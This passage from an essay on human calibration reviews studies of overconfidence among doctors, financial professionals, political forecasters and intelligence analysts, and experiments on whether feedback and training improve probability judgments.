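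The internists correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and only 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. If a rating of 7.2 means 72%, they were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 points on the harder ones.

The same doctors, with the same years of feedback, were moderately overconfident about one pair of cases and severely overconfident about the other. The difference in calibration between doctors and weather forecasters must therefore partly reflect how hard each group's cases are.

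The figure of 58 points is weak evidence about ordinary practice, because it depends on which cases the researchers chose. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that a study with only a few questions may happen to include too many that most people get wrong, and nobody can be perfectly calibrated on such "deceptive" items. An internist who rarely meets such cases could do badly in this study and still be fairly well calibrated over a year's patients. But the gap on the easier pair of cases suggests that the hard cases weren't the only problem.

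The more confident the internists were, the fewer additional diagnostic tests they requested. If doctors do the same with real patients, overconfident doctors will order fewer of the tests that could prove them wrong, which will help keep them overconfident.

### What does a doctor find out afterwards?

Even a doctor who has doubts may not order the test that would settle them. Dawson notes that cost, ethics and practical difficulties often keep clinicians from performing the definitive test, so they miss feedback that could help them recognize their mistakes.

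Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski studied selective feedback in *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic* (1981). Physicians relied on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but didn't order them for every patient who had it. They favored the signs that appeared to go with pneumonia in the patients they chose to X-ray. These signs predicted pneumonia less accurately than the signs associated with it across all cases, including those they hadn't X-rayed.

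Suppose 40 of 1,000 coughing patients have pneumonia, and only 20 of those 40 have a fever. A doctor who X-rays only patients with a fever will find 20 cases, all of them feverish. She may conclude that a normal temperature rules out pneumonia, because she has no X-rays of the other 20.

Selective testing doesn't explain why the 90% estimates were so wrong. Christensen-Szalanski's *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* reports that doctors were more likely to order an X-ray when they thought pneumonia was more probable. The patients they rated at 90% should therefore have been among those they were most likely to X-ray. If most of those X-rays were clear, the doctors had evidence that they were overconfident. They may have explained away each clear X-ray separately, or forgotten how sure they had been.

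Doctors who treat patients without testing them get less feedback on their diagnoses. Suppose a doctor is 90% sure that each of 100 patients has pneumonia and gives them all antibiotics. Only 20 have it, and most of the others have coughs that would clear up anyway. If 95 of the 100 are well a month later, the doctor could easily take this as confirmation of 95 diagnoses, although at least 75 of those patients never had pneumonia. Sore throats can mislead doctors in the same way, since most get better with or without antibiotics.

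A doctor may never hear about patients who don't recover, because they may go to another clinic or end up in hospital, where somebody else makes the diagnosis. Emergency doctors hand over many patients to colleagues within hours, and they may not learn what happened to those they sent home. When a patient dies, an autopsy can reveal a disease that everyone missed, but hospitals perform few autopsies.

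Doctors don't notice that they diagnosed a disease the patient didn't have if the patient recovers regardless of treatment, or that they missed a disease if the patient goes elsewhere for care. They may therefore become overconfident both when diagnosing a disease and when ruling it out.

Doctors who see all their own patients' outcomes can still misjudge how common those outcomes are elsewhere. Dawson cites a study in which surgeons estimated the death rate for their hospital's entire surgical service. Those in high-mortality specialties, such as neurosurgery, gave estimates more than twice as high as those in low-mortality specialties, such as urology. Both groups seem to have relied too heavily on their own patients.

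### The intensive care exception

Intensive care is the medical setting in these studies that most resembles rain forecasting. Doctors often learn within days whether a patient has survived, and death is hard to misinterpret. If good feedback produces good calibration, doctors should be well calibrated in intensive care.

*Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit* (Winkler and Poses, 1993) compared four types of physicians who estimated patients' chances of survival. All four groups appeared reasonably well calibrated. The physicians with the most experience and expertise performed best overall, and the groups differed mainly in discrimination, the ability to tell apart patients who would survive and those who would not. Experience may therefore have improved discrimination more than calibration, which was already reasonable in the less experienced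 groups.

Intensive care physicians can also be better than a statistical model at distinguishing patients who will die from those who will survive. *How Well Can Physicians Estimate Mortality in a Medical Intensive Care Unit?* (McClish and Powell, 1989) compared physicians' predictions for 523 patients with those of a model based on APACHE II, a widely used score of illness severity. The ROC area, a measure of this discrimination, was 0.89 for the physicians and 0.83 for the model.

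Not every intensive care team was well calibrated. In *Forecasting Survival in the Medical Intensive Care Unit*, physicians and nurses estimated each patient's chance of survival several times during the stay. They were fairly good at distinguishing patients who would survive from those who would not, but their estimates were consistently too low, even though the outcomes were clear and prompt.

Doctors' predictions can affect whether patients survive. *Clinician predictions of intensive care unit mortality* reports that doctors withdrew ventilators, dialysis and drugs that support the circulation more often when they gave the patient less than a 10% chance of survival. Their predictions were more strongly related to death than illness severity scores were. The doctors may have noticed signs of decline that the scores missed, but some patients may have died because doctors withdrew treatment.

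Treatment decisions could make pessimistic forecasts look well calibrated. Suppose doctors give each of 100 patients a 5% chance of survival, when 20% would survive with full treatment. They withdraw life support from 75 patients, who all die, and five of the other 25 survive, so the overall survival rate matches the 5% forecast. The teams that underestimated survival may therefore have been even more pessimistic than their records show.

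The American Hospital Association's *Study looks at ability of physicians, nurses to predict outcomes* summarizes a study of 303 patients in five intensive care units. Physicians were most accurate about whether patients would be alive after six months, even though doctors learn sooner whether patients survive their hospital stay. Nurses were most accurate about hospital survival, and both groups were least accurate about patients' later mental functioning. The physicians' results suggest that prompt outcomes aren't all that matters, but some outcomes may be easier to predict than others, and overall accuracy is different from calibration.

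The physicians and nurses were also more accurate when they felt confident, whereas the internists were almost as sure about the hard cases as the easy ones.

### Are doctors just unused to numbers?

Keren suggested that doctors are poorly calibrated because they rarely state probabilities and so get little practice at turning a feeling of certainty into a number. Kuipers, Moskowitz and Kassirer (1988) also say that physicians rarely reason with mathematical probabilities in their everyday work and tend to make errors when they do.

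Keren's idea could explain some of the evidence usually cited for the value of feedback. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* lists bridge players, weather forecasters and professional oddsmakers as people who receive regular feedback and show little or no overconfidence. But oddsmakers and weather forecasters also work with numbers every day, unlike most doctors.

A doctor who says "90%" may mean only that she would treat the patient. In *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, Christensen-Szalanski reports that most physicians seemed to have a cutoff probability above which they acted as though the patient had the disease. Using a cutoff is a sensible way to decide, but the cutoffs varied widely between physicians. The physicians may have disagreed about how bad it would be to miss the disease or to treat a healthy patient. Or they may have used the probability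 scale differently, so that one physician's 30% meant the same degree of certainty as another's 70%.

The evidence from intensive care suggests that Keren's explanation is at least incomplete. Doctors there probably don't often state percentages either, yet all four groups in Winkler and Poses's study were reasonably well calibrated. The emergency doctors did fairly well too. People can apparently give sensible probabilities without much practice when the event is clear and they know roughly how often it happens. Practice with numbers may matter more for coughs and sore throats, where doctors often don't learn the true rate of disease.

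### Do training and feedback help?

Berwick and Thibodeau (1983) asked 56 pediatricians at different stages of training to estimate the probability of a positive result for 392 chest X-rays and 595 throat cultures, which had similar base rates (28.6% and 32.9%). Pediatricians with more training were better calibrated about the X-rays and better at predicting which would show pneumonia. For throat cultures, neither skill improved consistently with training.

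The speed of feedback may have contributed, since a doctor can often see an X-ray during the same visit, while a throat culture takes a day or more to grow. Strep may also be harder to recognize from a child's symptoms. But poor cues alone don't explain poor calibration, since the pediatricians could have relied on the base rate. The study also compared different doctors at each stage instead of following the same ones through training, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

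Long practice doesn't reliably produce accurate estimates of common risks. In *Generating pre-test probabilities*, 819 doctors in Australia and the UK estimated the chance of disease in written cases before any testing. About 55% came within 20% of the correct figure for heart disease and stroke, but only 6.7% did so for deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot. None of the demographic, educational or practice characteristics the researchers examined substantially predicted accuracy.

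Training can improve calibration without changing how people judge their own certainty. A trainee who says she is 80% sure but is right 65% of the time will become calibrated if her accuracy rises to 80% and her stated confidence stays the same. This may partly explain the pediatricians' results with X-rays, since they also became better at recognizing pneumonia.

The same problem arises in experiments on feedback. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (2023) reports an experiment in which 125 Dutch interns diagnosed chest X-rays. They were randomly assigned to receive no feedback, to learn whether each diagnosis was right, or to learn that and also why the correct diagnosis was correct. Such explanations can make interns better at reading X-rays, so a closer match between confidence and accuracy wouldn't by itself show that they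 had become better at judging how certain to be.

Improving doctors' probability estimates may not change their decisions. Poses, Cebul and Wigton (1995) reached this conclusion in *You Can Lead a Horse to Water*. They used data from an earlier controlled trial at university health services in Pennsylvania and Nebraska to examine whether improving doctors' estimates of the chance of strep throat affected their use of antibiotics. They decided on this analysis after the trial was over, so it is weaker evidence than a trial designed to answer the question.

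Treatment cutoffs could explain this result. If a doctor prescribes antibiotics whenever she puts the chance of strep above 10%, training that lowers her typical estimate from 60% to 20% will correct most of her error without changing her prescriptions. Doctors may also prescribe antibiotics because the patient expects them, in which case the probability hardly matters.

Other kinds of feedback do change doctors' decisions. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* describes a study in which feedback to emergency doctors, especially by email or other digital tools, reduced unnecessary CT scans. The doctors may have become better at judging which patients needed a scan, or they may have ordered fewer because they knew their scans were being tracked. Researchers could find out by asking doctors to record their estimate of the probability of disease before deciding whether to scan, then following up all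 the patients, scanned or not.

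## Why are stock pickers and political forecasters overconfident, and does scoring them help?

Stock pickers and political forecasters both tend to be overconfident. Stock pickers get better outcome data than almost any doctor, since share prices are exact and public, so nobody can dispute whether one rose. But little of what a stock picker knows helps predict the next change, because prices already reflect it. More of what political forecasters know helps them predict events, but their outcomes arrive slowly and people argue about what happened. The main exception to this overconfidence is a team of Canadian intelligence analysts, who were well calibrated even though nobody routinely scored them.

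### How long does it take to tell skill from luck?

Suppose a fund manager's skill really does earn two percentage points a year more than the market. In any one year her lead varies around that average with a standard deviation of six points. If the years are independent and the leads follow a bell curve, she will beat the market in about 63% of years. To have an 80% chance of showing that her lead isn't luck, while allowing a 5% risk of finding skill where there is none, she needs

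Years = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 6 / 2]² ≈ 71

An edge of four points would take about 18 years to detect, and an edge of one point about 282.

A five-year record doesn't reliably separate skill from luck. The skilled manager, whose true average lead over the market is two points, still has about a 23% chance of being behind it after five years. An unskilled manager with the same volatility has the same chance of averaging a lead of two points or more. A firm that employs 100 unskilled managers can therefore expect about 23 of them to look at least as good as the skilled manager really is, and each will have five years of accurate figures to support a belief in their own skill.

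### More finance courses, worse forecasts

*Probabilistic Forecasts of Stock Prices and Earnings* (Yates, McDaniel and Brown, 1991) reports forecasts that 14 undergraduates and 17 graduate students of finance made for 31 companies on the New York Stock Exchange. For each company, they divided 100% probability among six ranges of price change over one quarter, from a fall of more than 10% to a rise of more than 10%. They had ten days, could consult any source, and competed for small cash prizes.

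The score added up the squared errors for all six ranges, so it ran from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Someone who gave every range the same one-in-six chance would always score 0.83. The median undergraduate scored 1.15 and the median graduate student 1.20. Copying the past frequencies from the folder the researchers handed out would have given a score of 0.73.

Neither group could tell which shares would do well. The graduate students did worse because they varied their forecasts more from company to company, and students who had taken more finance courses scored worse. Yates and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the graduate students relied on cues that didn't predict anything, though the students may instead have misused useful cues.

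Weak cues alone don't explain why the students scored worse than the equal-chances forecaster, because they could all have given every company the same forecast. Training in finance seems to have given them bad reasons for treating shares differently.

One quarter is limited evidence, and this one was unusual. About 61% of the shares rose by more than 10%, compared with 28% in the figures the students had. But the students also forecast company earnings, which should be more predictable than prices. On those forecasts, both groups again scored worse than the equal-chances forecaster, and the graduates again did worse than the undergraduates.

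Regular scoring did not solve the problem in an earlier experiment that Yates and colleagues describe. In 1972 Staël von Holstein reported on 72 people, including bankers and stock market experts, who forecast 12 share prices two weeks ahead. Every two weeks he gave them a score for their accuracy so far. They hardly improved over 20 weeks, and only three did better than someone who always gave each of the five possible ranges a 20% probability. They could not have learned from an overall score that they needed to spread their probabilities more evenly instead of studying the companies harder.

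### Professionals against psychology students

Torngren and Montgomery (2004), in *Worse Than Chance*, compared professionals with laypeople in two studies that used 20 shares and a horizon of 30 days. The professionals were Swedish analysts, brokers and financial journalists, and the laypeople were psychology students. Participants saw two shares at a time, picked the one they thought would do better, and said how sure they were, from 50% up. Montgomery (2013), in *Ekonomiska prognosers psykologi*, gives the results:

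| | Average confidence | Picks that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, first study | 63% | 40% |
| Professionals, second study | 67% | 40% |
| Students, first study | 58% | 50% |
| Students, second study | 59% | 52% |

The students were overconfident by seven or eight points and the professionals by 23 and 27. Both groups had expected the professionals' errors to be half the size of the students', but they were about the same size. The professionals said they relied mainly on what they knew about the companies, while the students said they guessed, went by intuition, or looked at the previous month's results. Montgomery suggests that the professionals' knowledge gave them arguments for whichever share they already leaned toward.

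Professionals are probably not worse than a coin toss in general, since anyone could then profit by doing the opposite. The participants in each study judged the same shares over the same month, so a mistaken view common to many of them could have pulled the whole group below 50%. Later studies had mixed results. Hemlin (2016) also found that Swedish professionals did worse than chance, this time at predicting three-month returns on stock indices and sectors. But Montgomery describes a larger study of American analysts' price targets for 417 companies, which found a correlation of 0.11 between forecast and actual price changes, slightly better than chance.

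A correlation of 0.11 between forecasts and returns is of little practical use. If both follow a bell curve, an analyst with that correlation would pick the better of two shares about 53.5% of the time, so a stated confidence of 65% would still be far too high.

This kind of overconfidence is much easier to detect than skill. By NIST's sample-size formula, about 140 independent picks would reveal a gap between 65% confidence and 53.5% accuracy. Someone who recorded ten picks a month would have enough in 14 months, or somewhat longer if the picks tended to succeed or fail together. The manager in the first example could find out that she was too confident decades before she could prove that she was skilled. Few people in finance could do this check, because they don't record their probabilities. Yates and colleagues wrote that probability forecasts were virtually unknown in everyday financial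 practice, where analysts would simply name a figure for next quarter's earnings.

### Finance chiefs and the 80% range

For *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey surveyed company finance chiefs over ten years and collected more than 13,300 forecasts of the stock market's return. Each forecast included a range that the executive thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual return. Only 36% of the ranges contained it.

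McGraw Hill's *Overconfident CFOs*, a textbook note on the study, says the executives gave an 80% chance that the return would fall within 14.5% of their forecast. The middle 80% of actual returns spanned 42.2 points. If returns followed a bell curve and the ranges were well centered, ranges reaching 14.5 points either way would have contained about 62% of returns, and ranges 14.5 points wide in total would have contained about 34%, so the figure is probably the total width. If so, the executives' ranges were about a third as wide as they should have been.

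The 13,300 forecasts covered only about ten years of returns, including the 2008 financial crisis. Hundreds of executives missing the same crash is little more evidence than one executive missing it. But according to the textbook note, their ranges were also much too narrow in calmer periods. Ben-David and colleagues found that executives who were miscalibrated about the market were similarly miscalibrated about their own companies.

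*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) tracked individual finance chiefs across 14,800 forecasts made over 12 years to see whether they learned. Their forecasts of the return were neither too high nor too low on average, so the problem was the width of their ranges. According to a summary in Benefits Canada, executives whose range missed the actual return adjusted it by about 7.5 percentage points, but needed another 23.1 to be well calibrated. Even the executives with the longest records never became well calibrated.

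The executives did learn from outcomes, but each miss closed only about a quarter of the remaining gap. At that rate, closing three-quarters of the original gap would take five misses. Misses become rarer as the ranges widen, so with one-year forecasts this could easily take a decade. The executives could have seen immediately how wide an 80% range needs to be by looking at a table of past annual returns.

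### Political experts before the tournaments

Philip Tetlock published the best-known study of political forecasting in 2005. According to Collins in *Expert Political Judgment*, for almost 20 years Tetlock asked experts to rate the chances of three possible outcomes on a scale of 0 to 10. The outcomes might be, for example, that a government would lose strength, hold its position or gain strength at the next election.

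The political experts in Tetlock's study were overconfident, and those with more experience were no more accurate. They did better than undergraduates, but even the best experts' forecasts explained only about 20% of the variation in outcomes, and the better statistical models beat the experts easily. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) reports these comparisons. The forecasters it studied had a typical calibration gap of 12.7 percentage points, 25% smaller than the gap for Tetlock's experts, which was therefore about 17 points.

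Political experts can usually find out which party won an election. They may still learn little about their own judgment because they tend to take full credit for forecasts that look wise afterwards and explain away the rest, as Tetlock documented. This is easier when the forecast was vague or had no deadline.

### What the Good Judgment Project tested

Forecasting tournaments ruled out most of those excuses. From 2011, the US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored a contest among five university-based groups. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the winning group, the Good Judgment Project. Its volunteers gave probabilities on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would cease to be Italy's prime minister before January 1, 2012. They could update their probabilities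 until each question closed. Questions stayed open for about 100 days on average.

The researchers randomly assigned most volunteers to work alone or in teams, and to receive training or none. The more effective of two training courses took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Teams of up to 25 people shared information and criticized each other's reasoning online. The table gives average scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question. It uses Brier's original scale, on which answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

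| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no probability training | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Alone, with probability training | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| In a team, no probability training | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| In a team, with probability training | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Teams of the best forecasters from year 1 | | 0.19 |

Training lowered Brier scores, where lower is better, by about a tenth, and working in teams lowered them by rather more. Mellers and colleagues report that training and teams each improved both calibration and discrimination. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that the benefit of training lasted, with less than an hour of it improving Brier scores by 6 to 11% in a series of tournaments over four years. Practice seemed to help too, but the volunteers largely chose how much to forecast, so those who practiced more may have been keener or better to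 begin with.

The "superforecasters" in the last row were the top 2% of forecasters in the first year. They didn't fall back in the second year, as they would have if they had merely been lucky. Some political events are therefore predictable enough for a person's skill to show within a year, which is rarely true of share prices. The superforecasters' score also reflects working with one another, because the researchers grouped them into elite teams.

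The project's experiments didn't test whether keeping score makes people better forecasters, though the project is often cited as proof that it does. All the forecasters, trained or not, received Brier scores, and leader boards showed the best results in each condition. A test of scoring would need a group that made the same forecasts and followed the news but never saw a score. Untrained people who worked alone scored 0.40 in the first year and 0.39 in the second, which is little sign of rapid learning from scores, although the questions and some of the people had changed.

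The project's forecasters remained somewhat overconfident overall. Events they rated 95% likely happened about 85% of the time, and events they rated 80% likely happened about 75% of the time. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports these figures and compares them with the judgments of people who work in national security.

### Two minutes of calibration feedback

Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defense colleges in Canada, Europe and the United States. Each participant judged 30 to 40 statements and estimated the probability that each one was true. One statement, for example, was that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Most statements were about current facts, and a smaller number were forecasts.

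Statements that the officials rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Their average Brier score on the modern scale was 0.280, so they would have done better by answering 50% every time. They knew something, since the statements they rated more likely were more often true, but overconfidence worsened their score more than that knowledge improved it.

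Officials don't normally use percentages, which might have distorted their answers. Friedman checked this by having some of them choose from a standard list of phrases instead. The statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, so unfamiliarity with numbers doesn't explain much of the officials' overconfidence, though it may play a part for doctors.

In several of the surveys, a random half of the officials first spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants. They saw a calibration curve and read that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. These officials averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, which closed about 40% of the gap between the untreated score and the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Lower certainty accounted for 91% of the improvement.

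The officials in the experiment learned that people like them were too sure, and assumed the same was true of themselves, so they didn't have to learn from their own outcomes. The method is easy to use, but it is unclear whether the effect lasts, because the officials took only one survey. It also works only if the group is overconfident, since people who were already too cautious would have become worse calibrated.

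### The Canadian analysts

Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts in the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In one forecast, an analyst judged it very unlikely that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months. The internal version of each report gave the probability as a number, in this case 1 out of 10. Two outside experts later determined what had happened.

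The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of their forecasts. The Brier score was 0.074, which splits as

0.074 = 0.016 calibration error − 0.182 discrimination + 0.240 outcome uncertainty

The calibration error was small, and most of it came from underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes removed much of it by making the forecasts more extreme, for instance by changing 75% to 90%. This reduced the typical gap between forecasts and outcomes from 12.7 points to 4.6. They warn other agencies not to copy the adjustment without first studying their own forecasts.

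The unit had no tournament, and intelligence organizations don't routinely track the outcomes of their forecasts. The analysts must still have learned many of the outcomes, because anyone whose job is to follow a region will notice whether a war breaks out there. The study therefore shows that experts can become calibrated without being scored, but not that they can do so without learning the outcomes.

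The questions may have been easy. The analysts were writing reports and could choose what to predict, whereas tournament forecasters must answer other people's questions. The events the analysts predicted occurred about 40% or 60% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the questions were hard. If an analyst predicts that something won't happen and it doesn't, that counts as an event that occurred, so a list of safe predictions could produce the same figure.

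A high success rate also limits how overconfident someone can be. Someone who is right 94% of the time can be overconfident by at most six percentage points, even if they claim certainty every time. The researchers wrote in Policy Options that the underconfidence was unsurprising for this reason.

Easy questions can't fully explain these results, however. Forecasts that experts classed as harder were more underconfident than the easier ones, whereas people usually become more overconfident as questions get harder. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up covering 3,622 forecasts, also found good calibration with some underconfidence in the 2,013 it could score. It found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the results. The reports' most authoritative judgments were as good as the rest.

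Another possibility is that the scoring left out the failures. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts couldn't be clearly judged right or wrong, because they were too imprecise or their outcomes were too mixed. When Mandel and Barnes gave these cases partial marks, the Brier score rose only to 0.090, but it would have risen further if most of them were really mistakes. In the clear cases, the analysts were right 94% of the time, with an average confidence of about 86%. If they were equally confident in the doubtful cases and got at least half of those wrong, their overall success rate would drop to about 85% or lower, and they might have been overconfident.

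### Does having to defend a forecast help?

Mandel and Barnes favor accountability as the explanation. The analysts usually consulted other experts and officials, and they had to defend each forecast to a manager, who had the final say. Tetlock's experts knew that their answers would be anonymous and that researchers would analyze them in bulk. A person who expects a skeptical colleague to ask "why 90%?" has a reason to look for objections beforehand. The analysts were more cautious on questions that mattered more to policymakers, which fits this explanation. But they made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, so they weren't just playing safe by staying near 50%.

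Accountability could also explain why the Canadian analysts did so much better than Friedman's officials, who answered alone, within minutes, and with nothing at stake. But the analysts also specialized in their regions and had time to do research, and either advantage could account for much of the difference. Working in intelligence doesn't guarantee good calibration, either. Friedman cites a study of 199 American judgments about nuclear proliferation that were overconfident at first and improved over time, and another of 99 forecasts by American analysts that were poorly calibrated overall.

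Review might improve a forecast because the reviewer knows something the analyst doesn't, or because the analyst thinks harder when expecting a review. An agency could separate these effects by telling a random half of its analysts that a manager will question their forecast, having all of them record a probability before anyone else sees the draft, and scoring both that probability and the final one.

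## Does outcome feedback itself improve calibration?

Seeing the outcomes of predictions one at a time only sometimes improves calibration. In experiments, people improve more reliably when they see how their stated probabilities compared with the outcomes over many cases. Even then, the improvement often doesn't carry over to other tasks, and part of it may be a general loss of confidence rather than better judgment.

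Experiments can test whether outcome feedback improves calibration by giving everyone the same questions and varying only what participants find out afterwards. Comparing professions can't settle this, because professions differ in much besides feedback.

### Training people with their own calibration curves

In their 1976 review, Lichtenstein and colleagues found plenty of evidence that untrained people are poorly calibrated, but little research on whether training helps. Two of the reviewers, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, tested this in *Training for calibration* (1980). In each of 11 sessions, people stated 200 probabilities for general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. After each session, the researchers gave each person a calibration curve and scores, and discussed the results with them for five to ten minutes. People learned a lot, but almost all of the improvement followed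 the first round of feedback. A second experiment, with only three sessions, produced the same pattern.

The training helped modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others. About a third of the participants already seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before the training.

The trainees became better calibrated from the summary alone, even though the researchers didn't tell them which answers were right. People can therefore learn calibration without outcome feedback on any single case, as long as somebody else knows the results and adds them up.

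The effect may also have lasted. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, retested 15 trainees between three months and a year later and compared them with 12 untrained people and eight calibration researchers and assistants, including themselves. Everyone answered 500 questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people.

| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
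|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus share correct | +5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Calibration error | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Answers given as certain | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Share of "certain" answers that were correct | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Rise in confidence for each point of extra accuracy | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trainees had less than half the calibration error of the untrained group, although the difference amounts to only about 0.006 on the Brier score. The comparison is also weaker than a randomized one because the untrained people had answered a job listing, while the trainees were those who agreed to come back.

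The researchers were all underconfident. They knew that people tend to be too sure, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff think the researchers overcorrected. An earlier group of 19 employees at a similar institute, who knew nothing about calibration, had been severely overconfident.

The last row of the table compares the easier half of the questions with the harder half. If people judged difficulty perfectly, their confidence would rise by one point for every point of extra accuracy. When the trainees' accuracy rose by 20 points, their confidence rose by only about six. They had become less confident overall, but they were no better than untrained people at recognizing which questions were hard.

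This makes their good calibration partly luck. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that the trainees would be neither overconfident nor underconfident on a test where they got 63% right, compared with 78% for the untrained group. The trainees got about 68% right on the retest, close to the 67% they scored in their last round of training. On an easier test, they might have looked worse calibrated than the untrained group.

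### Showing people their record or teaching them the subject

In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (1992), Benson and Önkal asked people to make 55 forecasts about football games in each of four sessions. Before each of the last three sessions, participants received either outcomes or one of three types of performance feedback. Calibration feedback improved calibration and reduced the tendency to give events too high a probability. Learning only the outcomes made little difference. Discrimination feedback didn't improve performance on any measure, probably because a discrimination score doesn't help anyone work out which team will win.

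Stone and Opel compared calibration feedback with art history lessons. They recruited 84 students who knew little about art, showed them 100 slides of paintings and sculptures, and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. One randomly chosen group then saw their own calibration curves and received two to five minutes of individual advice, mainly to avoid extreme probabilities where appropriate. Another group had a half-hour art history lecture and a practice quiz. The rest did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides.

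| | Calibration feedback | Art history lesson | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, hard slides | 18.8 → 10.6 points | 17.6 → 18.4 points | 18.8 → 16.8 points |
| Overconfidence, easy slides | 4.2 → −2.2 points | 4.1 → 11.2 points | 4.9 → 2.3 points |
| Discrimination, hard slides | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Brier score, hard slides | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

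On the hard slides, calibration feedback reduced overconfidence by about six points more than no training did, or roughly half a standard deviation judging by the reported test statistics. The lesson improved discrimination by about one standard deviation. Neither method helped with the other skill. On the easy slides, the benefit of calibration feedback was too small to distinguish from chance.

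The lesson made students more overconfident about the easy slides, even though they got more of them right. Stone and Opel suggest that the lecturer presented the features of each period as fairly absolute rules, so students thought they had learned more than they had. Medical schools may have a similar effect, because they teach doctors the signs of disease but rarely how confident to be in a diagnosis based on those signs.

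For the students who saw their curves, most of the improvement came from no longer answering 0% or 100%. Most of their later answers were between 30% and 70%. They still scored 0.259 on the hard slides, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50% every time. The students who had the lesson were more overconfident but scored better, at 0.233, because they knew more about the paintings.

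### Why single outcomes teach so little

Suppose someone says "70%" and wonders whether her true success rate is 70% or only 50%. If she considers the two equally likely and then fails once, the odds that the true rate is 50% rise to

0.5 / 0.3 ≈ 1.7 to 1

That is about 63%, hardly enough to change her mind, and one success would push her back the other way. But if she learns that she was right in 25 of her last 50 cases, the odds become

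(0.5 / 0.3)²⁵ × (0.5 / 0.7)²⁵ ≈ 78 to 1

As with forecaster B in the rain example, the evidence is in the total.

A few outcomes can be enough to reduce overconfidence if they are surprising. Stone and Opel describe a 1987 experiment by Arkes and colleagues, who gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who learned how badly they had done were slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others remained overconfident. If someone's 90% confidence in each of five answers were justified, she would get four wrong less than once in 2,000 tries, so even without a calibration curve, that result is a clear sign that her confidence is too high.

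Outcome feedback can also increase overconfidence. In a 1997 study by Stankov and Crawford, people who received it on a vocabulary test became more overconfident, presumably because they felt they were doing better than they were. Petrusic and Baranski found in the same year that outcome feedback improved calibration when the task was difficult but not when it was easy. Stone and Opel conclude that outcome feedback helps when it gives people an accurate idea of how well they are doing, as a summary of their performance does.

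Some experiments provide more support for outcome feedback alone. Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995) tested feedback on stock-price forecasts and found that calibration improved in every feedback group, including the one that received only simple outcomes, so part of the gain may have come from practice. Du and colleagues (2012) found that adding performance feedback to outcomes was no more effective than outcomes alone.

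### A large test of "correct" and "wrong"

*The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* (Haddara and Rahnev, 2022) tested the effect of simple right-or-wrong feedback on 443 people. Each person saw 330 grids of Xs and Os for half a second each, said which letter was more common, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. About half of the people, chosen at random, then saw "correct" or "wrong" after each answer.

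The feedback didn't help people see the difference between the grids. Both groups scored about 1.8 on a standard measure of perceptual sensitivity. The feedback also didn't help them tell their right answers from their wrong ones. On a similar measure, the group with feedback scored 1.23 and the group without it scored 1.33, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Feedback did slightly strengthen the relationship between people's accuracy and their average confidence. With feedback, the more accurate participants were somewhat more confident than the less accurate ones (a correlation of 0.27), whereas without it they were no more confident (0.006). Even with feedback, differences in accuracy accounted for only about 7% of the variation in average confidence. Because the ratings weren't probabilities, they can't be used to tell whether either group as a whole was overconfident.

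The benefit disappeared when both groups moved on to a nearly identical task without feedback, judging whether red or blue circles were more common. In a second experiment, 60 people did the letter task for seven days and 3,500 trials. Even that much feedback didn't improve their perception or their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The experiment was too small to test whether feedback improved their general level of confidence.

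These were simple visual judgments, and forecasters might learn more from outcomes they can think about and explain. But the result fits the experiments on general knowledge, in which feedback changed people's overall confidence more than it improved their sense of which answers to doubt.

### Better judgment or only more caution?

Most training experiments can't distinguish better judgment from greater caution, because participants start out overconfident and any drop in confidence looks like progress. Kelly and Mandel happened to find an exception, reported in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024). They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial course that provided both outcomes and calibration feedback. The course also taught techniques such as assuming that one's answer is wrong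 and explaining why.

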